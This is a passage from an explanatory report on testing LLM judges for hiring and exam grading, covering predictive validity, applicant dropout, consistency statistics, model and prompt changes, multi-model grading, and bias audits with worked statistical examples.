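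The recruiters also gave nearly half of their scores between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. So many candidates were tied that the cut-off for the top tenth was the same as for the top quarter. An employer who wanted a short list would have needed another way to choose among the tied candidates. Recruiters who used more of the scale seemed to predict better, but a comparison of only four recruiters is very weak evidence.

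Replacing recruiters with an LLM may not fix the compression of scores. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) tested nine LLMs on answers to interview questions and found that the models used a five-point scale as if it had about two levels. Scores were widely spread in Avery and colleagues' experiment, but they came from a trained engine.

### Getting a job and doing it well

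Avery and colleagues know who changed jobs but not how well those people did in their new jobs. They treat a new job as a sign of quality because stronger candidates should get more offers. That is reasonable up to a point, since everyone in the sample was looking for work. But some people get hired partly because they interview well, and a move to a worse job counts as a success in these data.

A high score may also predict that a candidate will get a job partly because other employers act on similar scores. Over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the platform, and its AI had scored millions of interviews, so a candidate who scored well at one employer may well have been scored by the same tool, or a similar one, at the next. Even a tool that favored an arbitrary way of answering could then look accurate, as long as enough employers used tools that favored it too.

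Avery and colleagues don't address this possibility. They check whether out-of-date LinkedIn profiles could explain the result, and they adjust for education, experience and employment status, but neither check shows how later employers made their decisions. The question is more pressing because the recruiters' scores predicted those decisions poorly. If people at those employers had decided unaided, one might expect human scores to predict their decisions about as well as the AI's scores did.

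There is also an innocent explanation. The tool learned from several experts' ratings of many thousands of interviews, so its score is close to an average expert opinion, which is steadier than the judgment of one tired recruiter. Comparing candidates who went to employers that use AI screening with candidates who went to employers that don't would help to tell the explanations apart. For now, the study is good evidence that the tool predicts success in the job market but weak evidence that it predicts good work.

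Other research only partly fills the gap. Liff, Mondragon and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, tested trained interview-scoring models in five organisations. The scores had a correlation of 0.24 with the outcomes measured there, which means they accounted for about 6% of the variation. An employer comparing such figures needs to know which outcome each one is based on, such as sales, a manager's rating or staying for a year.

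Training LLMs on the scoring task seems to help. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that LLMs trained on the task gave the best results and LLMs given only instructions gave the worst, though even those showed some validity. A more favourable conference paper, *Generative AI Scoring of Constructed Responses* (2026), found that an LLM's scores predicted retention performance as well as human scores did.

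### Candidates without a score

Interview scores can only compare people who complete the interview. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, 40% of those invited to a one-way interview completed it. In a control group with no interview, 85% confirmed that they were still interested, so the one-way interview cut continuation by 45 percentage points, or 53%. The control group only had to click a link, so the comparison is rather harsh on the one-way interview. But 68% of those invited to a live Zoom interview took part, though that group had only 94 people.

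The one-way interview drove away strong applicants as well as weak ones. Among the top tenth by résumé score, 92% continued in the control group and 44% in the one-way group. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to finish a one-way interview, while in the control group women and men continued at about the same rate. Video put off slightly more people than audio. Telling applicants that an AI would judge them lowered completion by 3 percentage points, which could be chance, so most of the loss came from the one-way format.

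In a separate survey experiment with 606 people from the same occupations, those who imagined being invited to a one-way interview thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, while those who imagined a live interview thought it had invited 21%. The one-way group also rated the process less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8. An employer might therefore lose fewer applicants if it invited fewer and told them so. Either way, it should count the applicants who drop out.

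### A small validation plan

Before testing the system, the employer or school should finalize the model, prompt, rubric and cut-off score, and write down which results would stop deployment. If the prompt includes scored sample answers, those answers must not be used in the test.

About 200 real interviews or exam scripts, drawn at random, are enough for a first test. Two experts score each one without seeing the AI's score, each other's score or the candidate's name. A third expert settles any disagreement that affects whether the candidate passes. One of the usual recruiters or teachers also scores every case blind, so that both their scores and the AI's can be compared with the experts'. Scoring all 200 cases takes each person 50 hours, at 15 minutes a case.

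If the experts would pass 100 of the 200 and the AI rejects 10 of those, the best estimate of its wrongful rejection rate is 10%, and the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. An organisation that can't accept 18% needs a larger sample. A sample of 200 will usually reveal a gap of ten percentage points between the AI's overall error rate and the recruiter's, but it can't reliably detect a gap of three points.

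| Test | Material | Stop deployment if |
|---|---|---|
| Blind marking | 200 real cases scored by the experts, the usual staff and the AI | the AI wrongly rejects more good candidates than the staff do, or its plausible worst rate is above the limit set in advance |
| Missing qualification | 100 of those cases with one important fact removed | the relevant score fails to fall in more than 5 |
| Same facts, new wording | the same 100 cases, reworded | more than 5 cross the cut-off |

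The limits of 5 in 100 are a judgment, in line with the 95% mark that Castleman and colleagues use. A small excess of wrongful rejections might be due to chance, but the employer should collect more cases before using the AI. If the AI fails and someone rewrites the prompt, the next test needs fresh cases, because the new prompt may work only on the old ones.

Checking scores against later outcomes takes longer. The organisation should choose the outcome before it sees any results, such as a supervisor's rating after six months or the mark in the next course, and hide the AI's scores from whoever gives the rating. It should also accept a few randomly chosen candidates who scored below the cut-off. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24 requires about 135 people, and a correlation as weak as the one between the AI's scores and new jobs in Avery and colleagues' data requires about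 400. A small employer won't hire that many, so it should ask the vendor for results from similar jobs and keep a person in charge of every rejection.

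## Measuring whether scores are consistent

Ines missed the cut-off by one point, so her employer should find out whether the same AI judge would give the same transcript a 13 again. Four checks measure consistency. Repetition comes first because it shows how much scores vary when nothing has changed. The other three checks need that figure as a baseline, since the same variation will affect their results.

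| Check | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Score the same input again | Standard deviation of a candidate's scores, and the share of runs that change the verdict |
| Use another model | Difference in average score, and Krippendorff's alpha |
| Change the order of the candidates | Share of comparisons in which the winner changes |
| Reword the answer without changing its substance | Average change in score, and the share of verdicts that change beyond ordinary variation |

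### Scoring the same answer again

An LLM normally chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and testers usually set it to 0 to get stable scores. This helps, but some models' scores still vary between repeats. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* ran its nine LLMs at a temperature of 0 or the lowest available. GPT-5.4 gave an interview answer the same rating on every repeat in 80% to 100% of cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in only 10% to 50%.

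*Rating Roulette* (2025) found similar variation in the verdicts of LLMs that judge chatbot answers. On one set of open-ended questions, the most reliable model gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. On another set, increasing the number of runs from three to five barely changed the estimates, so a few repeats per case are enough to show whether a model is inconsistent.

A stable average takes more runs. Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, had six LLMs score what aspiring school principals wrote or said about hiring teachers. They ran each model 50 times on a training sample and found that the averages settled after about 10 runs. They also asked the models to rate their confidence in each score, but the ratings were of little use because about nine in ten fell between 0.6 and 1.0 and they tended to rise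 with the scores. The spread of the repeated scores is a better way to choose which cases a person should review.

### One candidate on both sides of the cut-off

Suppose an AI judge's scores for one candidate over repeated runs average 74 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 4, and the cut-off is 73. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an employer that runs the judge once has about a 40% chance of rejecting her. The employer couldn't learn this from the one score it sees, whether that score is 71 or 76.

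A slightly weaker candidate who averages 72 has a 40% chance of passing. If the employer scores each of them once, there is a 16% chance that the weaker one advances and the stronger one doesn't. A candidate who averages 80 fails only 4% of the time, so the variation in scores that can decide whether the first two pass rarely changes her result.

Averaging several runs helps, but slowly. With 10 runs, the chance of rejecting the candidate who averages 74 is still 21%, and with 25 runs it is 11%. So Rubin and Grissom's 10 runs may be enough to describe how a model scores, but too few to decide a case one point from the cut-off.

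Averaging also can't correct an error that every run repeats. A hundred runs on Ines's faulty transcript would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measured repeatability separately from agreement with people. It had two small LLMs score each response three times on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Agreement beyond chance

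Kappa allows for lucky matches between two markers. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of runs, models or people, and it still works when some scores are missing:

alpha = 1 − W / A

W is the average squared difference between two scores for the same candidate. A is the average squared difference between any two scores in the table, whichever candidates they belong to. As with kappa, a value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By convention, 0.80 counts as good agreement and 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. This version is for numerical scores, and other versions measure the differences in other ways.

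In the invented example below, three AI judges score four candidates from 1 to 5.

| | Mixed group | Similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 3, 3, 4 | 3, 3, 4 |
| Candidate 2 | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Candidate 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 4 |
| Candidate 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Alpha | 0.86 | −0.10 |

Like kappa, alpha is lower when the candidates are alike. In both groups, the third judge gives two candidates one point more than the other judges do, so W is 0.33, but A is 2.30 in the mixed group and 0.30 in the similar one. An employer shouldn't use scores with a low alpha to choose among candidates, whether the cause is erratic judges or similar candidates.

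The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between answers rather than from differences between runs or judges, so it also depends on how varied the answers are. In *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision*, GPT-5.4 mini gave identical ratings on every repeat in 60% to 80% of cases but had an ICC of only 0.34, because it rated almost all the answers alike. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical ratings in only 20% of cases but had an ICC of 0.73, because its ratings differed much more from answer to answer. A deployer who asks a vendor for either the rate of identical ratings or the ICC should ask for both.

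Across the nine models, the ICC ranged from 0.16 to 0.85. The preprint states that only one model passed the usual threshold of 0.75, but its table shows three. Its main finding is that the models used only about two of the five levels. They rated 77% of cases "Leaning Hire", never used "No Hire" and almost never used "Strong Hire". But the test had only ten answers, one for each question, all from a popular interview-preparation guide. A careful recruiter might also rate ten polished sample answers alike, and no recruiter rated them for comparison. The result therefore doesn't show that LLMs can't tell terrible answers from excellent ones, but it is a good reason to include both when testing a scale.

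### Swapping the model

A model can give the same rating every time and still disagree with another model in the same product line. In the same preprint, GPT-5.4 Pro always rated the sample answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire", while GPT-5.4 mini always rated them "Leaning Hire". Alpha across all nine models was 0.52. The preprint stresses that models of one brand can disagree more than models from rival companies, but this finding applies mainly to OpenAI's models. Two Gemini models ranked the answers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94, and two Claude models had a correlation of 0.89.

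Testers need to check both whether two models rank candidates in the same order and whether they are equally strict. Correlation only measures the first. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models had similar correlations with human scores, all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. Whether a student near a pass mark passed would depend heavily on which model the school used.

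Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found the same problem when LLMs judged AI-written answers to workplace tasks. They compared 33 combinations of model and prompt with ratings from workers with experience in the relevant occupations. Twenty-five of the 33 ordered the answers reasonably well, agreeing with the workers on at least 60% of pairs when a tie counted as half. But the share of answers rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9% across the 33 combinations, while the workers rated 61.1% acceptable.

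Similar average scores don't guarantee similar pass rates either. On a nine-point scale, one of Lyu and Thompson's judges averaged only 0.12 points above the workers, yet it accepted about 78% of the answers because its scores bunched around the threshold. An employer choosing a new model should therefore compare how many candidates pass, and which ones, before looking at any correlation.

Vendors may also replace the model without the employer asking them to. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and every change shifted the scores, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. One provider cut off access to a model halfway through the study. A school that upgraded its model between two terms could mistake the shift in scores for a decline in its students' writing.

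The remedy is for the school to keep a fixed set of human-scored essays and have the AI rescore them whenever anything changes. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 such essays were enough to correct most of the correctable difference in strictness. In the worst case, the correction reduced the share of false fails at a cut-off from 56% to 10%. Rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five version changes. The correction doesn't remove disagreements about individual essays, and schools with other rubrics would need their own sets.

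Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right, because they make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a four-option question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In a résumé-rating test, the errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings used for comparison, which make both models look wrong in the same direction.

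### The form of the question

The same model can also judge a candidate differently depending on whether it gives a verdict, a score or a comparison. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested this in the first of two studies in *Can AI Judge You?*. They used Castleman and colleagues' method to produce 210 résumés, 15 for each of 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. For each job, one résumé had exactly the required qualifications, and the other 14 had up to three of those removed or up to three preferred qualifications added.

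Four open-weight models (ones anyone can download) judged the résumés in six formats: pass/fail, a 1–5 rating, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. Roy and colleagues ran each model 20 times per résumé at a temperature of 0. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, in which the average judgment fell when one required qualification was missing (first figure) and when three were missing (second figure).

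| Model | Pass/fail | 1–5 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 / 5 | 9 / 10 | 12 / 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 / 12 | 13 / 14 | 11 / 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 / 2 | 6 / 10 | 11 / 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 / 11 | 11 / 13 | 14 / 14 |

Pass/fail did worst, and with some models it was nearly useless. MiniMax's average score for the software engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed from the résumé. But the model still passed that résumé in all 20 runs, so an employer who saw only the verdicts couldn't have known that anything was missing.

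The 0–100 format has an advantage in this test because even a fall of a tenth of a point counts as a success, and some of those falls may be too small to affect anyone. Results for extra qualifications are even harder to interpret. Adding three preferred qualifications raised the 0–100 score in 9 to 14 jobs, depending on the model, and raised the pass rate in 0 to 4. But a candidate who already has every required qualification should pass every time, which leaves the pass rate no room to rise.

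More levels may also make it harder to match human scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that LLMs agreed with people most closely on a 0–5 scale. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier result, which concerned sensitivity to a missing qualification rather than agreement with human raters. A fine scale can also lead people to treat 74 and 75 as different when repeated runs on the same candidate vary by more than one point.

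The checklist format should be the easiest for a person to verify, since the model marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but their detection rates for missing ones ranged from 26% for MiniMax to 87% for DeepSeek. Experts agreed with the intended order of two versions in about 80% of their judgments, so the résumés were open to some dispute. But that can't explain the gap between MiniMax and DeepSeek, because both were tested on the same résumés.

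Roy and colleagues also looked for the cut-off score, from 0 to 100, that best reproduced each model's pass/fail verdicts. It was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron, and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. An employer that switched from DeepSeek to MiniMax and kept a cut-off of 73 could reject the fully qualified software engineer, whose MiniMax scores averaged 72.0.

Even the best cut-off often contradicted DeepSeek's verdicts. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passes and the share of fails that it reproduced, was only 78% for DeepSeek, compared with 99% for Nemotron. A cut-off that matches a model's verdicts perfectly may still be wrong, because the model may have misjudged the candidates. Employers therefore have to set the cut-off using candidates whom people have judged.

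### Changing the order

When a model compares two candidates, its choice can depend on their order, a problem that scoring them separately avoids. When Roy and colleagues showed the models two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second. Nemotron chose it 58% more often and DeepSeek 45% more often. Those two models chose it less than half the time when it came first. Because the models could also declare a tie, this doesn't establish the paper's suggestion that they preferred the weaker candidate.

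The researchers presented four résumés in all 24 possible orders and asked which candidate should advance. The strongest candidate was chosen most often, but its chances fell as its résumé moved from the bottom of the list toward the top. Swapping the names on the résumés mostly made no significant difference.

An employer can reduce the effect of presentation order by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same candidate wins both times. For Ines's employer, comparing all 212 candidates with one another would take 22,366 pairs, or 44,732 runs, while scoring them one at a time takes 212 runs. Comparisons make more sense for a handful of finalists, and even then someone should report how many winners changed with the order.

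### Rewording the answer

The last check is the rewording test described earlier, in which the score should stay the same because the facts do. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes a more demanding test, in which an LLM rates a confident and a hedged version of the same interview answer from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and depth. But hedging can change the substance of an answer. "I think there were no wrong loads" is weaker evidence than "there were no wrong loads", so a lower score for it might be fair. A tester should add hedges only where the doubt is irrelevant to the rubric.

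Ordinary variation between runs can easily look like an effect of the wording. In the earlier example of a candidate who averages 74, two runs on an identical transcript give different verdicts 48% of the time. If a tester rewords the transcript between runs and the verdict changes, the change is therefore almost no evidence that the wording mattered. Even with 10 runs on each version, a difference of less than about 3.5 points between one candidate's average scores could easily be chance.

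A tester can detect smaller shifts by pooling many candidates. With one run on each version of 100 answers, and the same standard deviation of 4, the tester can detect an average shift of a little over one point. The tester should also score the 100 original answers twice and count how many verdicts change. The validation plan allows no more than 5 of 100 reworded cases to cross the cut-off. That limit only makes sense if far fewer than 5 cross it when the wording is unchanged.

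The wording of the rubric also affects scores. Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics in both of the study's languages and checked whether the models kept the same order from harshest to most lenient. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.89 in Portuguese but only 0.56 in English. An employer that rewords its rubric should therefore repeat the checks, even if the meaning looks the same to a person.

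### Three graders who read each other's marks

Ipeirotis and Rizakos used three models to grade the New York University oral exams, which 73 students took in two classes. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 each read the transcript and gave 0 to 4 points on each of five criteria, for a total out of 20. Each model then read the other two assessments in full, without knowing which models had written them, and either revised its scores or defended them with evidence from the transcript. Claude then combined everything into one grade. Grading cost less than a dollar per exam.

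| Before → after reading the other assessments | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All three models gave the same score on a criterion | 29% → 74% | 49% → 86% |
| Scores differed by two points or more | 11% → 1% | 1% → 0% |
| Alpha | 0.52 → 0.86 | 0.65 → 0.90 |
| Gemini's average total above Claude's | 3.25 → 1.08 | 1.97 → 0.38 |

Gemini was the most lenient grader in both classes, before and after the discussion, although the second class used a newer version. Claude and GPT-5 ended up with almost identical total scores, with alphas of 0.97 and 0.99. Leaving Gemini out would have made the agreement look even better, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos kept it because a lenient grader makes the strict ones justify their deductions. That reason is sensible, and it also shows why an organisation shouldn't choose its graders by how well they agree.

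The higher alphas don't show that the grades became more accurate. Once the models have read each other's scores, their scores are no longer independent, and one model may have changed a correct score to match the other two. If speech-recognition software transcribed the student's words incorrectly, all three models will base their scores on the same errors. The first-round alphas of 0.52 and 0.65 are the better measure of how consistently different models apply the rubric. To find out whether the whole procedure is consistent, a university would have to run it twice on the same transcripts and compare the final grades.

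The models may be anchoring, which means drifting toward the scores they have seen. Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept that they can't rule this out, but they argue that the models were reasoning. In their worked example, a model lowered its score for problem framing because a peer had pointed out that the student ignored second-order effects. It also lowered the score for communication. It did not lower two other scores, and for one of them it cited the student's plan to escalate difficult contracts to in-house lawyers.

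They also note that Gemini, the most lenient model, changed its scores the most. This is poor evidence against anchoring, because plain averaging would produce the same pattern. In the first class, Gemini started at an average of 16.3, GPT-5 at 13.7 and Claude at 13.0. Gemini then moved about 44% of the way toward the average of the other two, Claude about 45% and GPT-5 about 32%. The worked example is better evidence, but it is only one case, and a model can write a good reason for a change it would have made anyway. Showing the models an assessment with deliberately altered scores would test for anchoring directly. If they move toward the altered scores as readily as toward real ones, the changes are mostly due to anchoring.

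The instructor and a teaching assistant independently marked all 36 exams from the first class, and the instructor's marks were closest to Gemini's. After reading the stricter models' evidence, the instructor agreed with most of their deductions. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call the comparison informal and leave blinded marking by experts to future work. The instructor may have been too generous at first, partly from knowing which topics the course had taught badly, or the stricter models may have anchored the instructor too. If the instructor's first marks were right, the models' discussion moved Gemini, the most accurate of the three, away from the correct grades.

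The remaining disagreement can help decide which exams a person should check. Ipeirotis and Rizakos proposed auditing an exam whenever the total scores from Claude and GPT-5 differ by more than one point, or Gemini's total is more than two points from their midpoint. This rule selected one of the 37 exams in the second class. The rule can't detect an error that all three models share, so a low audit rate shows only that they rarely disagree.

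NYU Stern, the university's business school, now offers the system to instructors elsewhere, and more than 1,000 students have used it. Under the current rule, the system flags an exam when the models' scores are still more than two points apart on a criterion or more than three points apart on the total, and holds the grade until a person has reviewed it. This rule is looser for totals than the published one.

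Consistent grading also can't make up for an inconsistent examiner. The AI examiner in the first class had instructions to pick one of eight case studies at random, but it chose the same one in six of the first seven exams. After the researchers removed that case, it chose another in 14 of the next 22. It also asked several questions at once 31% of the time, and it interrupted students who had paused to think. For the second class, the researchers used ordinary code to pick the cases, which spread the exams across all eight, and added a check that cut the rate of multiple questions to 11%. The interruptions continued even after the researchers raised the permitted silence from 5 seconds to 15.

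## Testing for bias between groups

An AI judge can be perfectly consistent and still be biased. Two tests can detect this bias, and a system can pass either one while failing the other. The name-swap test changes only a candidate's apparent group, usually by changing the name, and compares the scores to check whether the judge treats otherwise identical candidates alike. The selection-rate test compares the share of real applicants from each group who advance, which shows how the groups fare in practice.

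### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose Ines's employer changes the names of all 212 candidates to swap their apparent gender, then scores them again. If the scores change no more than they do between ordinary runs, the AI judge passes the name-swap test. But if the rubric gives a point for five years of unbroken employment, women will lose that point more often than men because they more often take time off to raise children. The test can't detect this difference because changing names doesn't change work histories.

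A biased judge can also produce equal selection rates. Say 100 men and 100 women apply, 30 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified, and the judge takes a few points off anything with a woman's name on it. It might then pass 30 men and 30 women, which is an equal rate, but reject ten qualified women because of their names.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, reports both tests on the same 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. GPT-3.5 read each applicant's résumé and interview transcript and gave a hiring rating from 1 to 5. Women got the top rating more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants got it more often than White applicants. With a cut-off of 4, White applicants advanced more often and the gender gap almost vanished. With a cut-off of 3, all the groups were nearly level. These estimates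 were imprecise and couldn't separate bias from differences in qualifications.

For the name-swap test, the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed names, pronouns and titles, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. GPT-3.5 rated the female and minority versions moderately higher, so race and gender themselves affected its ratings.

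Removing names and pronouns altogether hardly changed the differences in selection rates, even though a judge that never sees a name must pass a name-swap test. The models could still infer race and gender accurately from what was left.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The usual measure for comparing selection rates is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines of 1978, treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The ratio ignores the number of applicants, so testers also calculate whether chance could explain the difference:

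z = (a − b) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m))

Here a and b are the two selection rates, n and m are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. If the groups had equal chances of selection, z would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 only 5% of the time.

| | Small applicant pool | Large applicant pool |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 60 of 200 (30%) | 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) |
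| Group B selected | 45 of 200 (22.5%) | 2,700 of 10,000 (27%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Plausible range of the ratio | 0.54 to 1.05 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| z | 1.7 | 4.7 |

In the small pool, p is 105 out of 400, or 0.2625. The denominator is 0.044, and dividing the difference of 0.075 by it gives 1.7. The ratio breaks the four-fifths rule, but the difference isn't statistically significant. In the large pool, the ratio is well above 0.80, but the difference is almost certainly not due to chance, and 300 more people from group B would have advanced if their group had advanced at group A's rate.

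*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) defines adverse impact as a ratio below 0.80 together with a statistically significant difference. Neither pool meets both conditions, but that doesn't show that either employer is free of bias. The first has too little data to tell, and the second has a real gap that may or may not be justified.

Small pools cause false alarms as well. With 200 applicants in each group and an overall selection rate of about 26%, a judge that gave both groups the same chance would produce a ratio below 0.80 for one of them about 18% of the time. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference between selection rates of 30% and 22.5%, an employer needs about 540 applicants per group. Ines's employer has 212 altogether. If half were women, and 24 men and 17 women reached the cut-off, the ratio would be 0.71, but three more successful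 women would raise it to 0.83.

New York City makes employers publish impact ratios for some hiring tools, but the federal rule may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines behind the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of discrimination law. The National Law Review reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which is responsible for the guidelines, expected to make a final decision in November 2026 on rescinding parts of them. Calculating impact ratios remains useful to anyone who wants to know how applicants fare, whatever happens to the rule.

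### Name-swap audits from 2024 to 2026

Human recruiters provide a baseline for judging bias in AI interviewers. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The companies contacted applicants with distinctively White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

The best-known early result on language models looked much worse. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. An employer can use one to find the résumés closest to a job advertisement. They put 120 names on more than 500 résumés and compared the résumés with more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured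 White names in 85.1% of tests and female names in only 11.1%. Black men did worst, losing to other groups in up to 100% of tests.

This result is now mainly of historical interest because the models only measured similarity between texts, not whether anyone could do the job. The finding also depended on the choice of names. Some names appear more often than others in the text that models learn from, and Wilson and Caliskan found that changing how names were matched by frequency could change whether White or Black names were favored in most of the tests. Shortening the résumés, which made the name a larger part of the text, increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%.

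Later audits of models that assess candidates mostly found smaller gaps, often in the other direction. The first version of Gaebler and colleagues' audit covered eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which generally rated women and minority candidates moderately higher. A later version covered 11 models, and the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* reports that the differences were often only a few percentage points. *FAIRE* (2025), a benchmark in which models score or rank résumés, also found noticeable differences by race and gender.

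*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest of these audits. It used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, with four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Fourteen models assessed the candidates one at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to giving each a phone screening. A second set of 48,048 pairs, tested on 13 of the models, compared men with women.

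The table shows the gap in "yes" answers, in percentage points, for five models. A plus sign means White or male candidates did better.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that significantly favoured White or male candidates. Of the other 13, nine significantly favoured Black candidates and four showed no clear racial gap. The largest gaps in the opposite direction to GPT-3.5 Turbo's were 3.01 points in favour of Black candidates (Llama 3.1 8B) and 5.80 points in favour of women (Claude 3 Haiku). Two of the nine racial gaps, those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are weak enough that they could be due to chance, given the number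 of tests.

Gao and colleagues rightly reject the idea that a reversed gap is a success. Denying a White man an interview because of his name is as unfair as denying a Black woman one because of hers. However, most of the measured gaps are smaller than the one Kline and colleagues found among employers, so many recent models treat names more equally on this test than human recruiters did.

*Minimal But Conditional*, a July 2026 preprint, tried to provoke bias in three current models by weakening the candidates, making the prompt more casual and adding the "culture fit" language that some employers use. Racial and gender bias stayed very small throughout. The audit also checked that the models could tell better candidates from worse ones (a positive control). Without this check, a finding of no bias might only mean that the models had ignored the résumés.

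The only systematic preference was for candidates who seemed more experienced. Most of this preference came from how the résumés were written, but a modest preference remained when the prompt was casual. The only open-weight model also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

### Why the results conflict

The age of the models is part of the explanation, and Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reduced or reversed an earlier preference for White names. But their audit includes only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5. Later training also can't explain why what is nominally the same model favoured White names in their audit but minority candidates in Gaebler and colleagues' study of teachers.

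The task and the form of the answer probably matter more there. Gao and colleagues asked for one word about a candidate for an entry-level job, while Gaebler and colleagues asked for a written summary and several ratings of an aspiring teacher. Gaebler and colleagues' result was fairly stable when they reworded the prompt in four ways, added an instruction to follow anti-discrimination rules, removed the interview transcript, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. An employer can therefore learn more from testing its own task once than from reading audits of the same model on other tasks.

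A test can miss a small bias when the model gives both candidates the same answer, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in 94% of Gao and colleagues' racial pairs. If a name lowers a candidate's score from 85 to 83, a model that only answers "yes" or "no" will usually still answer "yes". An audit of scores out of 100 may therefore reveal a bias that an audit of yes-or-no answers misses. That bias could still decide who gets the job if the employer ranks candidates by score.

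Sample size matters most when nearly all pairs tie, because only the pairs with different verdicts provide evidence about a preference. For GPT-3.5 Turbo there were 1,396 of these, and the White candidate won 953 of them. McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, uses the two counts of wins, b and c:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The result here is 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. An audit of the same model with only 200 pairs would find about 12 with different verdicts, split roughly 8 to 4. The result would be 0.75, and the auditor would report no significant bias. An auditor would need about 1,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

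The numbers also measure different things. Wilson and Caliskan's 85.1% is a share of statistical tests, while Gao and colleagues' 2.12 points is a difference in candidates' chances. With millions of comparisons, even a tiny preference can be statistically significant in nearly every test, so comparing them doesn't show how much bias has declined.

### Speech style, dialect and disability

A name-swap test doesn't change the candidate's words, so it can't detect a judge that penalises a way of speaking. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* tested for this with its confident and hedged versions of the same interview answers. Seven LLMs each scored sets of ten answers, 20 times per version. Confident answers averaged 3.28 out of 5 and hedged answers 2.61, about 20% lower. The abstract gives 25.6%, which seems to be the gap as a share of the lower score. Every model scored the confident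 versions higher, and candidates who hedged were also less likely to advance.

The written reasons showed the same pattern as the scores. Llama 70B described the answers as clear in 8 of 11 confident interviews and in none of the 11 hedged ones. It wrote that 5 of the confident candidates, and none of the hedged ones, clearly understood the technical material. An employer reading those reasons would have mistaken a difference in style for a difference in knowledge.

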